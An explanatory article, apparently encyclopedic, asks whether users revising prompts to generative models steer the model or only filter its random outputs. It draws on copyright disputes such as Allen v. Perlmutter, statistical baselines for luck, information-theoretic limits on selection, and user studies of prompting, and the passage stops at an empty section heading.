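# Does revising prompts convey what users want to generative models, or only filter the outputs?

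## The refinement loop and the specification gap

Generative models are AI systems that produce new text, images, sound or video on request. The first output is often not what the user wanted, so the user revises the request or picks among several outputs, and repeats this until something seems worth keeping. This cycle is the *refinement loop*. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for a cover letter and then ask for a less pompous one.

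Revising prompts looks like the exchange between a client and an illustrator, in which the client explains what they want and corrects a sketch, and the next sketch comes closer to what they had in mind. Users of generative models may be doing the same thing, but they could also end up with a good picture by trying many times and keeping the best one, or by coming to like something quite different from their original idea. The distinction also matters legally, because people who make pictures this way dispute with copyright authorities whether repeated prompting amounts to authorship.

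### Sampling, prompts, seeds and context

A generative model is trained on a large collection of examples, such as captioned photographs, and learns a probability distribution over possible outputs rather than one correct answer to each request. Some pictures are likely, others are unlikely, and most arrangements of pixels will practically never come up. The model generates by *sampling*, which means drawing an output *x* from the distribution *p*(*x* | *c*), where the condition *c* is whatever information the system feeds the model for this request. Changing *c* changes the distribution, while drawing again with the same *c* usually produces a different *x* from the same distribution.

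Sampling works differently for text and images. A language model samples a text piece by piece, and each piece changes the odds for the next. Many image generators are diffusion models. These start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps until a picture remains (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026, *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*).

The *prompt* is the part of the condition that the user writes. It can run to several paragraphs. In the image generator Midjourney, it can be a single word or emoji, according to the company's help page *Prompt Basics*. Many systems also accept pictures in the prompt.

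The *seed* is a number that fixes the random noise at the start, which Midjourney's *Seeds* compares to television static. Midjourney users can enter any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295. If they don't, the software picks a new one at random for every request, so the same prompt entered twice gives two different pictures. Keeping the seed fixed while changing the words makes the effect of the words easier to see, but the method is imperfect. Midjourney warns that a seed may stop working as expected after a break, and *Reproducibility*, Hugging Face's guide to its open-source diffusion software, says that even an identical seed doesn't guarantee exact repetition. A seed also doesn't help someone who has a particular picture in mind. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* that a model may well be able to generate the picture a user wants,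 but the user typically won't know which seed would produce it.

*Context* is everything the model receives along with the newest request: earlier messages, earlier outputs, uploaded files, and any instructions the application's developer has added. Systems differ in how much of it they keep. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes two options for developers. In one, the model generates a picture from scratch using a single prompt. In the other, the request is part of a conversation, and the user can follow up a picture with a remark as short as "Now make it look realistic". The model then either edits the existing picture or makes a new one. By default the model chooses which to do, but a developer can force either.

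How much a user has to write in a revision depends on whether the system keeps the conversation. If each prompt starts afresh, "make it darker" has nothing to refer to, so the user has to repeat the whole request and add that the picture should be dark. The short correction is enough when the system keeps the conversation, but the earlier requests and pictures remain part of the input and continue to influence the output.

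### One loop, step by step

Suppose a writer wants a children's book picture of a fox, seen from behind, reading under a lamp. She types "a fox reading under a lamp, for a children's book". She pictures the fox's back so clearly that it doesn't occur to her to mention it.

Her prompt leaves much open. Midjourney's help page lists subject, medium, environment, lighting, color, mood and composition as things a prompt can specify. She has given the subject and a hint about the lighting. "For a children's book" narrows down the medium, but the picture could still be a watercolor, a pencil drawing or something like a still from an animated film. The environment could be a study or a forest clearing, and the lamp a desk lamp or a street lamp. She has said nothing about composition, which includes the viewpoint. The finished picture will still have a medium, a setting and a viewpoint, so something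 has to settle whatever her prompt leaves open.

Some of the details a prompt leaves out come from what the model learned in training. Midjourney tells its users that its default style fills the gaps in short prompts, so the writer's foxes may all look rather alike in style. Chance determines other details. Yamamoto and colleagues give the example of a model that received only the prompt "capital letter a" and produced a dark green letter. The color emerged during generation, and a different seed might have produced a red one.

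A second program may also change the prompt before the image is generated. In the conversational version of OpenAI's image tool, a language model does this automatically. The example in OpenAI's documentation asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf", which leaves it unclear whose scarf it is. The rewritten prompt gives the scarf to the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style should be heartwarming. A similar rewriter might well specify that the fox is wearing spectacles.

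Finally, the system could ask the user questions. In a *mixed-initiative* interface, either the user or the system can take the next step, for example by asking, proposing or acting. The assistant in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) works this way. Before drawing anything, it can ask the user a question or fill in the most likely choice itself.

The writer gets no question. The first picture shows a fox in a green armchair, facing the viewer, with a book in its paws and a standing lamp behind it. She notices at once that the viewpoint is wrong. She also notices the armchair, which she had never thought about and now rather likes.

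Her next step depends on the system. If it starts afresh each time, she adds "seen from behind" to the prompt and submits it again. The seed also changes, so the armchair may well disappear along with the fox's face. If the system keeps the conversation, she can ask it to turn the fox around and leave everything else alone. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends roughly this procedure: feeding the last picture back in, requesting one change, repeating the details that must stay, and inspecting the result. Inspection is needed because repeated edits can still alter things the user meant to preserve.

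The second picture shows the fox from behind in its armchair, but its back hides the book, so the fox no longer seems to be reading. The writer had wanted both the view from behind and a fox that was reading, without seeing that they conflict, and she now has to decide something that was not part of her original idea. The fox could hold the book out to one side, or the picture could show the view over its shoulder. She asks for the view over the shoulder, gets four versions and keeps one. The decision to stop and keep an output is called *acceptance*. It does not imply that the picture matches what she wanted at the start.

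### The specification gap and Norman's gulfs

The *specification gap* is the difference between what a user wants and what the user's instructions determine. In the first prompt, the viewpoint is part of the gap because the writer wanted a particular one and her words didn't determine it. The pattern on the lampshade isn't part of the gap if she has no preference. A single open detail that matters to the user can therefore create a more serious gap than thousands that don't.

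The same thing happens with text. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor". The user may want a warm, slightly funny speech of about five minutes for a best friend's retirement party, ending with a good wish about golf. A model that receives only those five words can write a competent toast and still miss nearly all of this.

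The specification gap is distinct from two other kinds of failure. A model may fail to follow a clear instruction, as when the prompt includes "seen from behind" and the fox still faces forward. A model may also be incapable of producing what the user wants under any prompt. Neither of these is a gap in the instructions, but all three can look the same to a user looking at one bad picture.

Researchers in human-computer interaction had terms for this long before generative models. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gulfs between a person and a machine. The *gulf of execution* is the distance between what the user wants done and the commands the machine accepts. The *gulf of evaluation* is the distance between the machine's output and the user's goals, and it is wide when the user has to work hard to tell whether a goal has been reached. For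 example, a person who wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising, but whose display shows only the current level, has to watch the meter for a while and work out the rate.

In the fox example, the gulf of execution is the work of turning an imagined picture into words that will produce it. The gulf of evaluation is narrow for the viewpoint, which the writer can check at a glance. It is wider for other things she cares about, such as whether the fox looks like the same one as on the previous page. With text, it can be wider still. A request for a forty-page contract takes a minute to write, but a lawyer may need most of a day to find out whether the contract does what the client needs.

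Norman also described interaction as a cycle of seven stages, which Subramonyam and colleagues take as their starting point. The user establishes a goal, forms an intention, specifies the actions, executes them, perceives the result, interprets it, and evaluates it against the goal, repeating the cycle until the goal is met. The refinement loop is a version of this cycle. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because users can write in ordinary language instead of using menus and commands, but that unpredictable output may widen the gulf of evaluation. They add a third gulf, the gulf of envisioning, which is the difficulty of forming a suitable request.

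Norman's cycle assumes that the goal stays fixed while the user works toward it. The writer's goal had changed slightly by the second round, when she also wanted an armchair.

### Steering, filtering and goal shift

Repeated revision can lead to an accepted output in three ways. Let *A* be the set of pictures the writer would accept. Suppose she cares only about the viewpoint, and one in ten of the pictures from her first prompt shows the fox from behind.

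*Steering* is user input that changes which outputs the model is likely to produce, in the direction of the user's goal. It changes *c*. If adding "seen from behind" raises the share of suitable pictures from one in ten to eight in ten, the user has steered the model. Input that shifts the outputs in another direction isn't steering. Midjourney warns that a prompt for a party with "no cake" may produce a party with a cake, so adding those words may move the outputs away from the user's goal.

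*Filtering* is keeping or discarding outputs without changing what the model is likely to produce next. The user keeps *c* the same and draws more often. The chance of at least one suitable picture in *n* independent draws is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 34% for four pictures and 92% for twenty-four. Twenty-four is realistic, since the current draft mode described in Midjourney's *Draft & Conversational Modes* returns that many from a single prompt. The writer could therefore very probably get a picture of her fox from behind without mentioning the viewpoint.

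*Goal shift* is a change in what the user wants, caused by seeing the outputs. This time *A* moves. The writer looks at the fox in the armchair, sees the lamplight on its face, and decides that children will want to see the face after all. Hutchins and colleagues described something similar in the software of the 1980s. They wrote that users can bridge a gulf by coming to think about the task in the system's own terms, and that this may keep some intentions from arising. Such a change isn't necessarily bad. People do find out what they like by looking at things, and the writer may be right that children will want to see the face.

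In all three cases a contented writer saves a picture and moves on to the next page, so a satisfaction survey or a count of downloads would not distinguish them. The differences appear when she needs something more. If she steered, she has found words that do what she wants and can probably use them again for page two. If she filtered, each new picture still has only a one in ten chance of suiting her, and the odds fall quickly as she adds requirements. With three independent requirements, each met by one picture in ten, a batch of twenty-four has only about a 2% chance of containing a suitable picture. If her goal shifted, she is satisfied, but an editor who had commissioned a fox seen from behind would send the picture back, so her satisfaction is little evidence of whether the system can deliver what a person asks for.

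In practice the three are hard to distinguish, because a single revision can involve all of them. When a user adds three words and resubmits the prompt, she changes the condition and also draws a new sample, so a better second picture might be due to the words or to luck. Choosing can also become steering: saving one draft out of twenty-four is only filtering, but if she generates new versions of that draft, her choice becomes part of the next condition and changes what the model is likely to produce. An observer cannot tell from the accepted picture which of these happened without knowing what the user wanted before the loop began. The formal test that Vafa and colleagues devised starts from that knowledge.

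## Two accounts of the loop and a test that separates them

The U.S. Copyright Office has made a claim that suits this test. Its January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, concludes that someone who makes a picture by prompting alone doesn't have enough control to count as its author, and that revising the prompt doesn't change this. The Office describes a user who keeps editing and resubmitting her prompt as "re-rolling" the dice. She gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over the process, and the picture she keeps reflects her "acceptance of the AI system's interpretation".

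This is the most explicit form of the filtering account of the refinement loop. On the rival account, revision steers the output, because the user learns something from each picture and her later prompts make the picture she wants more likely.

### The Copyright Office's dice

The Office's evidence includes a small experiment in which it gave Google's chatbot Gemini a long prompt for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather. The picture had the spectacles and the pipe, but not the highly detailed wood that the prompt requested. The prompt left out the cat's breed, size, pose and expression, so the system filled these in, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

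The Office reasons that if a system fills this many gaps, and fills them differently each time, then the system determines most of what the picture looks like. It cites Udio, a music generator whose makers tell users that the same text, however detailed, describes an infinite number of possible tracks. In the Office's view, programs that rewrite prompts internally weaken the user's claim further, because they change the form of her contribution. The hours she spends on revision don't strengthen her claim either, since American copyright protects originality rather than hard work.

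The cat experiment shows that a prompt leaves a great deal open, but not that a different prompt would leave the odds unchanged. Rolling the same die twice will usually give two different numbers, and so will rolling an ordinary die and then a loaded one. Variation between outputs from a single prompt is therefore no evidence about whether the user can change the odds by revising it.

Some of the public comments the Office invited before publishing contain better analogies than the dice. The Authors Guild compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel until it lands on something the user likes. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, imagined a shopper looking for an elephant at sunset in a store that sells pictures of the African savanna, and argued that finding the picture doesn't make the shopper its author. The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association disagreed, seeing no difference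 between a user who prompts until the output matches what she wants and a painter who keeps dabbing until the canvas does.

The painter, however, starts each dab from the work already on the canvas, while the elephants that the shopper rejects have no effect on the next one on the wall. Prompting is more like painting if an attempt leaves something behind for the next to build on.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

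The best-known dispute over this concerns *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture of opera singers performing in Victorian dresses and space helmets. Jason Allen made it with Midjourney, and it won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen reported entering prompts at least 624 times, each time getting a grid of four pictures. He chose one, had Midjourney generate four variations of it, and picked an "acceptable" one. He then retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it.

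The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had generated. When he declined, the Office refused registration, and in September 2024 he sued in federal court in Colorado. Shira Perlmutter, named in the title of the case, heads the Copyright Office.

Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. According to *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), an article on Law.com, he relies on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic v. Sarony*, an 1884 Supreme Court decision about a portrait of Oscar Wilde. The defendant argued that a photograph has no author because a machine produces it. The Court disagreed because the photographer had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. Allen argues that a court should likewise look for the creative elements he controlled. He adds that courts have never refused photographers a copyright for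 failing to control exactly what their pictures show, and that the law has long protected works that owe something to luck.

The Office replies that the photographer in *Sarony* arranged the actual scene, whereas Allen described a type of scene, a tone and a style and left the arrangement to Midjourney. It argues that when one prompt yields pictures that differ in subject, composition and lighting, the person who wrote the prompt can't have decided those things, though it says that randomness doesn't disqualify a picture from copyright.

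Midjourney's resemblance to a camera doesn't establish whether Allen was steering or filtering, because photographers do both. A portraitist who moves a lamp changes what the camera will record. A sports photographer who takes six hundred frames of a match and keeps one is mostly filtering, once she has chosen where to stand. Allen has accepted one limit on filtering, since his lawyers acknowledged that picking a shell on the beach may not make a person its owner.

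Edward Lee, a law professor, argued in a September 2025 brief supporting Allen that the refusal contradicts both the statute and Supreme Court precedent, and that copyright law has to accommodate new methods of creating. The Office's report treats some editing tools more favorably than prompts. For example, the Office accepts that using Midjourney's region editor to mark part of a picture and regenerate only that part may amount to authorship. Earlier, when the report came out, Lee disagreed on his blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), that such selecting and editing can be separated from iterative prompting.

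Lee has a point, since regenerating a region also means writing a prompt and waiting to see what comes back. But it leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, as when a painter reworks part of a canvas, while a new prompt does not. The Office's lawyers rely on this difference when they write that nothing in the record suggests Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th.

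That may well be right as a description of the software, but the earlier attempts could still have influenced the 624th prompt through Allen. If he noticed that one phrase produced space helmets and another produced fishbowls, he could keep the first and drop the second, and the model wouldn't have to remember anything. We can't check whether he did this, because he refused to disclose his prompts, saying that it could be like explaining a magic trick. Someone with his first and last prompts and the same version of Midjourney could have run each prompt a hundred times and compared the results.

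Allen filed his last reply on February 27, 2026, according to the list of filings in the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Allen's case was still pending on July 7, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared.

### Authorship and control

The court could rule for either side without settling whether revising prompts steers a model. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but leaves the idea free to use. A prompt that supplies only ideas can therefore have an enormous effect on the output without giving the user any copyright in it.

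An example in the U.S. Copyright Office's brief shows how this can happen. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pictures, all of green, owl-shaped ceramic pitchers. They differed in the shape of the pitcher, the shade of green and the color of the owl's eyes. The Office takes this as proof that the user didn't determine the expression. But hardly any of Midjourney's possible pictures show an owl-shaped pitcher, and three words were enough to get one in all twelve. In factual terms, the prompt steered the model very strongly toward an idea, and chance decided most of the rest.

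In another of the Office's examples, the prompt only partly steered the output. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears on a rainbow background produced four bunnies with rainbows, but several had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked clearly unhappy. A user who cared about the ears would have had to reword the prompt or keep generating images from the same one, and the example doesn't show which would have worked better.

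A person can also be the legal author of a work despite having little control over the result. A nature photographer who leaves a camera in the woods doesn't decide when an animal steps into the frame. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that she may own the copyright in the picture anyway, because she chose the angle, the location and the exposure.

In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man who had made an image with Stable Diffusion was its author, citing his selection of over 150 prompts and his later adjustments. Japanese guidelines from 2024 list the number of attempts and the selection among outputs as factors to consider. These authorities seem to disagree with the American one mainly about what makes someone an author, and measuring how well prompts work wouldn't resolve that.

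An American ruling would have little bearing on current software in any case. The Office argues that the court should consider only whether the refusal was reasonable given the record before the agency, which documents Midjourney as it was several years ago. It adds in its brief that the case doesn't concern newer models that let users edit a picture step by step in plain English.

The remaining factual claim is that revising a prompt only gives the user another sample from the model. This can be tested only if the user's goal is known.

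### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

Vafa and colleagues begin by splitting a user's disappointment into two parts. Let *r*(*x*) be the reward a particular user would get from an output *x*, meaning how good that output would be for her purpose. Let *X* be the set of all possible outputs, *S* the smaller set that the model can produce, and *h* the output the user actually ends up with. Write *R*(*X*) for the highest reward available anywhere in *X*, and *R*(*S*) for the highest available in *S*. Then

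*R*(*X*) − *r*(*h*) = (*R*(*X*) − *R*(*S*)) + (*R*(*S*) − *r*(*h*)).

The left-hand side is the user's total shortfall. The first term on the right is the *producibility gap*, the part of the shortfall that arises because the model can't make the ideal output. The second is the *steerability gap*, the distance between the best output the model could have made for her and the one she got. The equation is trivial, since it just subtracts *R*(*S*) and adds it back, but it separates two complaints that sound alike.

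Suppose the writer from the earlier example would give her ideal fox picture ten points and the best one the model can draw nine, but she ends up with a picture she would give six. Her shortfall of four points consists of a producibility gap of one, which a better model might close, and a steerability gap of three, which a better way of guiding the present model might close.

A model can have a small steerability gap and still be unable to produce what users want. A model that could draw only one picture would have no steerability gap, because every user would get the best picture it can make, but its producibility gap would be very large for nearly everyone. Vafa and colleagues therefore want developers to measure both gaps.

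The reward *r* is in the user's head, and finding *R*(*S*) would require searching everything the model can draw. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by giving the user a goal. In their *target-reproduction experiment*, they have the model generate a picture, show it to a participant, and ask for a prompt that makes the same model reproduce it. The reward is the negative of the distance from the target, as judged by other people. Since the model has already produced the target, the smallest possible distance is zero and there is no producibility gap. The remaining distance between the target and the participant's picture is the steerability gap.

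This method is somewhat unrealistic. The participant can look at the target whenever she likes, whereas the writer has only an incomplete mental picture. The model also generated the targets itself from ordinary image captions, so they may be easier to reach than the odd things people sometimes want. But the experiment includes a record of the goal from before the first prompt, which Allen's case does not.

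The steerability gap measures how close the user got, and she can get closer either by writing better prompts or by generating more images and keeping the best. The gap alone therefore can't show whether the steering account or the filtering account is right. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to know how much closer the user would get by luck alone.

### What luck alone predicts

Suppose the Copyright Office is right in the strictest sense, and a revised prompt is only another roll of the dice. Give every picture a score for how well it matches the goal. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the attempts are independent, the average lead of the best of *n* attempts over the first is

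*n* ∫ *z* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*z*

standard deviations, where φ is the normal density, Φ is the share of the distribution below *z*, and the integral runs over all values of *z*. For five attempts this comes to 1.16. Someone who has learned nothing at all can therefore expect her best picture to beat her first by more than a whole standard deviation.

The last attempt has no such advantage, because it is drawn from the same distribution as the first. It therefore beats the first exactly half the time, however many attempts came in between.

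| Attempts | Average lead of the best over the first, in standard deviations | Chance that the last beats the first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 50% |
| 24 | 1.95 | 50% |
| 624 | 3.10 | 50% |

This may help explain why people feel that revising works. Even if changing the prompt has no effect, the best of five pictures will come after the first in four cases out of five. The user compares the two, sees progress, and remembers having changed the prompt in between.

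Luck also has sharply diminishing returns. Going from five attempts to 624 multiplies the work by 125 but doesn't quite triple the expected lead.

The figure of 1.16 depends on scores following a normal curve, which real attempts won't do exactly. The figure of 50% holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the attempts are interchangeable and there are no ties. Comparing the last attempt with the first is therefore the fairer check on whether a user is learning, although it can underrate someone who finds a good prompt on the third try and then makes it worse.

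### Averaging and the blind control

Steering can be added to the same model. Let the score of a picture be

*q* = *m*(*c*) + *e*,

where *m*(*c*) is the average score of all the pictures that condition *c* would produce, and *e* is the luck of the particular draw. For a system that starts afresh each time, *c* is essentially the prompt. Steering raises *m*(*c*). Filtering leaves *m*(*c*) alone and keeps a picture with a high *e*.

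*m*(*c*) is hard to estimate from only one picture per prompt. If a revision raises the average by half a standard deviation, which would be a respectable improvement, a single picture from the new prompt will still beat a single picture from the old one only 64% of the time. Neither the user nor an observer could distinguish that from chance in individual cases.

Generating many pictures from each prompt and averaging all their scores largely cancels out the luck. With 25 pictures per prompt, the same half-point improvement gives the better prompt the higher average 96% of the time. Filtering can't affect this comparison, because nobody chooses among the pictures. If the user's last prompt has a higher average than her first, the later prompt makes suitable pictures more likely.

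A new prompt may be useful even if it doesn't raise the average score. If it doubles the spread of the scores without changing their mean, the best of five pictures will beat the mean by 2.33 of the old standard deviations instead of 1.16, so a user who plans to generate five pictures and keep one will be better off. Counting the share of pictures above some threshold of acceptability would usually detect this improvement.

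Averaging does not remove another kind of luck, which is that a user can find a better prompt by accident. If she changes "reading" to "absorbed in a novel" just for variety, and this happens to turn more foxes around, *m*(*c*) goes up, but not because of what she knows about the goal. If she tries five wordings and keeps the one that did best, she is filtering prompts instead of pictures.

A *blind control* measures this. The user's first prompt is rewritten without access to the target, and the experimenter records how much closer the resulting pictures get to it. Vafa and colleagues used a language model that was given only the first prompt, not the target or any pictures. Any progress it makes must come from luck, general skill at writing prompts, or information about the target that was already in the first prompt.

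Rerunning the first prompt would be a simpler control, but it would be too easy to beat. Different wordings have different averages, so rewording varies the results more than redrawing does, and the best of a more varied set tends to be better. If wording contributes as much variation as the draw, the spread grows by a factor of about 1.4, and the expected lead of the best of five rises from 1.16 to 1.64 even without any steering.

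The blind rewriter also needs the same number of attempts as the user. With twenty rewrites instead of four, the lead expected from luck alone rises from 1.16 to 1.89, which would make the comparison unfair to a user who had only four revisions.

Vafa and colleagues' rewriter achieved 52% of the users' improvement, which is compatible with a good deal of steering by the users and does not mean that revision is half useless. Suppose a user steers well, so that each of her four later prompts has an average one standard deviation above the first. Her best picture will beat her first by about 2.05 standard deviations on average. A blind rewriter whose prompts are no better on average than the first will still gain 1.16, or 57% of her improvement. The rewriter may also write prompts differently from people. If it habitually adds helpful detail, it will make users look worse at steering than they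 are, and if its rewrites are all much alike, it will make them look better.

Combining the two methods would give the clearest answer. An experimenter would average over many pictures from the user's last prompt and compare the result with the same average for a set of blind rewrites. Averaging removes the random variation between pictures from the same prompt, and the blind rewrites show how much improvement can come from chance changes in wording.

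### How much a choice can convey

Even a user who only filters conveys something about what she wants, because her choice of output carries information. The argument so far may suggest instead that filtering is mere luck and puts nothing of her own into the picture. The U.S. Copyright Office comes close to this view when it quotes with approval a comment that choosing a single output "is not itself a creative act". That may be correct as law, but we can still set an upper limit on how much information the choice carries.

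Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing one of *k* outputs can distinguish at most *k* different wishes, so it conveys at most log₂ *k* bits. Picking from a grid of four conveys up to 2 bits, and picking one draft out of twenty-four conveys up to 4.6.

If each of Allen's 624 prompts had produced one picture, and he had chosen one of them, his choice would have conveyed at most 9.3 bits. Counting all four pictures in each grid brings the total to 2,496 and raises the limit to 11.3 bits.

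These are upper limits, which a choice reaches only if every output was equally likely to be chosen beforehand. If twenty-three of twenty-four foxes have two heads, the writer will predictably choose the other one, so her choice reveals almost nothing about her. A careless choice also conveys little.

Choosing one word from a list of a thousand conveys up to 10 bits, so a single well-chosen word in a prompt can carry more of the user's intention than picking one picture out of 624. But the model may not follow the prompt, as when Midjourney didn't give the bunny low ears, and then the information never reaches the picture. A user who instead picks a picture of a bunny with low ears is sure to get them.

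The fox was seen from behind in one picture out of ten, so selecting for that view takes about 3.3 bits. Three independent requirements that are each this rare take about 10 bits, and 624 pictures have only a 46% chance of including one that meets all three. Each further bit doubles the number of pictures needed, so twenty bits would take more than a million.

Filtering thus conveys some of the user's intent, but only a little. It can convey more if the system generates new pictures from each one the user picks, because the bits from successive rounds can then add up. Ten rounds of choosing one picture in four could convey up to 20 bits, and the user would have to look at only forty pictures.

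Neither the blind control nor the count of bits can detect a goal shift. The blind control compares every picture with one fixed target, so a participant who came to prefer a different picture halfway through and worked toward it would score poorly at steering. The count of bits limits how much a choice can reveal about the user's wishes at the moment she chooses, and that limit is the same whether she arrived with those wishes or acquired them from the pictures.

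If the writer decides that children should see the fox's face after all, her final picture might score three out of ten by her original goal and nine by her new one. Someone who asked for her rating only at the end would hear nine and could easily credit her prompts for the high score.

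## Putting a wish into words

The writer with the fox has no target to look at, unlike a participant in a target-reproduction experiment. She has to turn what she imagines into a request, and some of her intent can get lost before the model generates anything.

This is the gulf of envisioning, which Subramonyam and colleagues define as the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. Norman's cycle includes a step for forming an intention, but designers of older software could mostly take that step for granted because people don't need to think for long about what they want from a Bold button. A generative model takes over most of the later steps, so forming the intention becomes the main part of the user's work.

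Putting a wish into words is hard because people usually work out what they want while doing the task. Someone writing a toast plans a little, writes a little, rereads it and changes the plan. If a model writes the toast, they have to plan it without drafting it. Subramonyam and colleagues compare this to explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one. Most people know how, but they leave out steps they would have remembered while making it.

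### Three gaps

Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf according to what the user doesn't know.

The *capability gap* is not knowing exactly what the task should be. Even cutting two pages of text to one involves deciding what matters most and which nuances to keep. For the fox picture, an illustrator would decide where the lamp stands, how the fox can hold a book so that someone behind it can see it, and whether this fox has to match the one on the previous page. The writer hasn't made these decisions yet, so no choice of words could convey them.

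The *instruction gap* is not knowing how to tell the model what to do. The writer might ask for a fox "facing away" and get one that faces away from the lamp. *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (2026) gives an example from app screen design. A designer who asks for a "trustworthy" look may mean blue, which people associate with trust, or a traditional typeface, or plenty of white space. She may know which of these she wants without realizing that the word doesn't specify it.

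The *intentionality gap* is not knowing what to expect from the output, which makes the output hard to judge. The writer sees at once that the fox is facing the wrong way, because she had imagined it from behind. She hadn't imagined the furniture, so she can't say whether the armchair is right or whether the model could have done better.

Better wording directly addresses only the instruction gap. Looking at outputs can help with the other two gaps, as when the writer realized from the hidden book that she had a decision to make. But what she sees may also change what she wants.

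The three gaps come from theory and an analysis of existing interfaces, neither of which measures how often each gap occurs. Subramonyam and colleagues cite an older study of artists who drew still lifes. Those who spent more time handling and rearranging the objects produced work that experts judged more original, and they had more professional success years later. This fits the idea that forming an intention is a large part of the work, but the artists who explored more may simply have been better artists.

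*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core challenge, even though models have improved. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out several steps by themselves, three participants struggled to turn their goals into concrete instructions. They began with broad requests that left out the assumptions and standards the work should follow, so the system filled these in.

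### Watching people write prompts

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* by Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that people without expertise in AI revised their prompts by trial and error and seldom worked out systematically why a prompt had failed.

A user who judges each prompt change by a single output will discard some good changes, because chance often hides a real improvement.

The models of early 2023 were much weaker than today's, so the study is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what prompting can achieve. But its basic observation has held up in a larger sample. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled study of 120 beginning programmers at three institutions, who struggled both to write prompts for code and to edit them when the code was wrong.

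People seem to explain their wishes differently to other people than to models. *Beyond Prompts* (2024) describes an experiment with four pairs of participants, each a user and an assistant. Each user worked on the same task twice, once with GPT-4 and once with the human assistant, for up to fifteen minutes each. The researchers chose tasks that participants had said they cared about, such as finding gifts for family or learning web development. The assistants could consult GPT-4 themselves, so their help didn't depend on what they already knew about the task.

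The assistants asked users for background, examples, the reasons behind their remarks and their opinions of each suggestion. When the assistants consulted GPT-4, they passed on only what seemed to fit. The users explained what was wrong with a suggestion, corrected misunderstandings and volunteered more context. When users worked with GPT-4 directly, they received long lists, skipped the items they disliked and continued with the ones they liked.

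The users steered the human assistants, but did more filtering with the model. For example, someone who picks a gift for her sister from a list doesn't tell the model what she liked about it. If she says that her sister hates anything that needs charging, she rules out a whole category of gifts, and the remark applies to every later suggestion.

The experiment had only four users, and the published results are preliminary. Users could speak to the human assistants but had to type to GPT-4, which might by itself explain why they interrupted the assistants and told them more. The results also do not include a measure of whether anyone found a better gift.

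### Building worlds from text

*From Prompts to Worlds* (Pyae, 2026) observed 24 people making three-dimensional environments with Marble, a commercial system from World Labs. Most were students, and all had used general AI tools before. They could describe any world they liked, explore it with mouse and keyboard, and revise it until they were satisfied or wanted to stop. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers recorded their screens and logged every prompt. Marble also accepts other kinds of input, but Pyae restricted participants to text.

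Participants could easily say what a world should be about. Short lists such as "Christmas tree and lobby and family gathering" often produced something that fit the idea. They found it much harder to describe layout, scale and position. Even participants who disliked a layout tended to add things, such as beach chairs or nightfall, without saying where anything should go. Pyae calls this *asymmetric expressibility* and attributes it to language conveying meaning and mood well but proportions and positions badly.

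There are other possible explanations. A theme would succeed more often than an exact layout even if language conveyed both equally well, because many different worlds contain a Christmas tree and a family, but very few have the staircase exactly where the user imagined it. Some failures also had causes other than the difficulty of putting a wish into words. One participant asked for "only one table and some sofa", with three people sitting on it, and Marble didn't reliably produce the right number or arrangement. That prompt is clear enough about the table, so Marble failed to follow it, and a larger vocabulary wouldn't have helped. The fox writer could easily have written "seen from behind", but she had trouble noticing that she needed to.

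Many participants found that small revisions had no predictable effect on the layout, so they gave up on fine adjustments and rewrote the whole prompt. One participant added details and got a second world that looked just like the first. He then wrote a new prompt from scratch and "got exactly as he wanted". But the new prompt also produced a new random sample, so this may have been luck.

Pyae blames the system more than the users for these breakdowns. A world usually took 8 to 16 minutes to generate and sometimes more than 30. One participant noticed that a single prompt had used 2,000 credits, and several couldn't find the controls for reusing a prompt. The working part of a session lasted 30 to 45 minutes, enough for about five worlds at most, so hardly anyone could have tested one phrase at a time to find out what it did. But everyone used the same slow system, so the study can't show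 how much better they would have done with a fast one.

Participants' comments are weak evidence that a world matched what they wanted. One said that Marble got the prompt "pretty much spot on". Pyae asked participants to describe the world they intended before they started, which gives a better record of their goals than a final interview would. But the study's scores cover usability, engagement and the sense of being in a real place, not how closely the finished world matched the description. Even that comparison would be incomplete, because a participant who can't put a layout into words for Marble probably can't describe it aloud to a researcher either.

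### Revising and diagnosing

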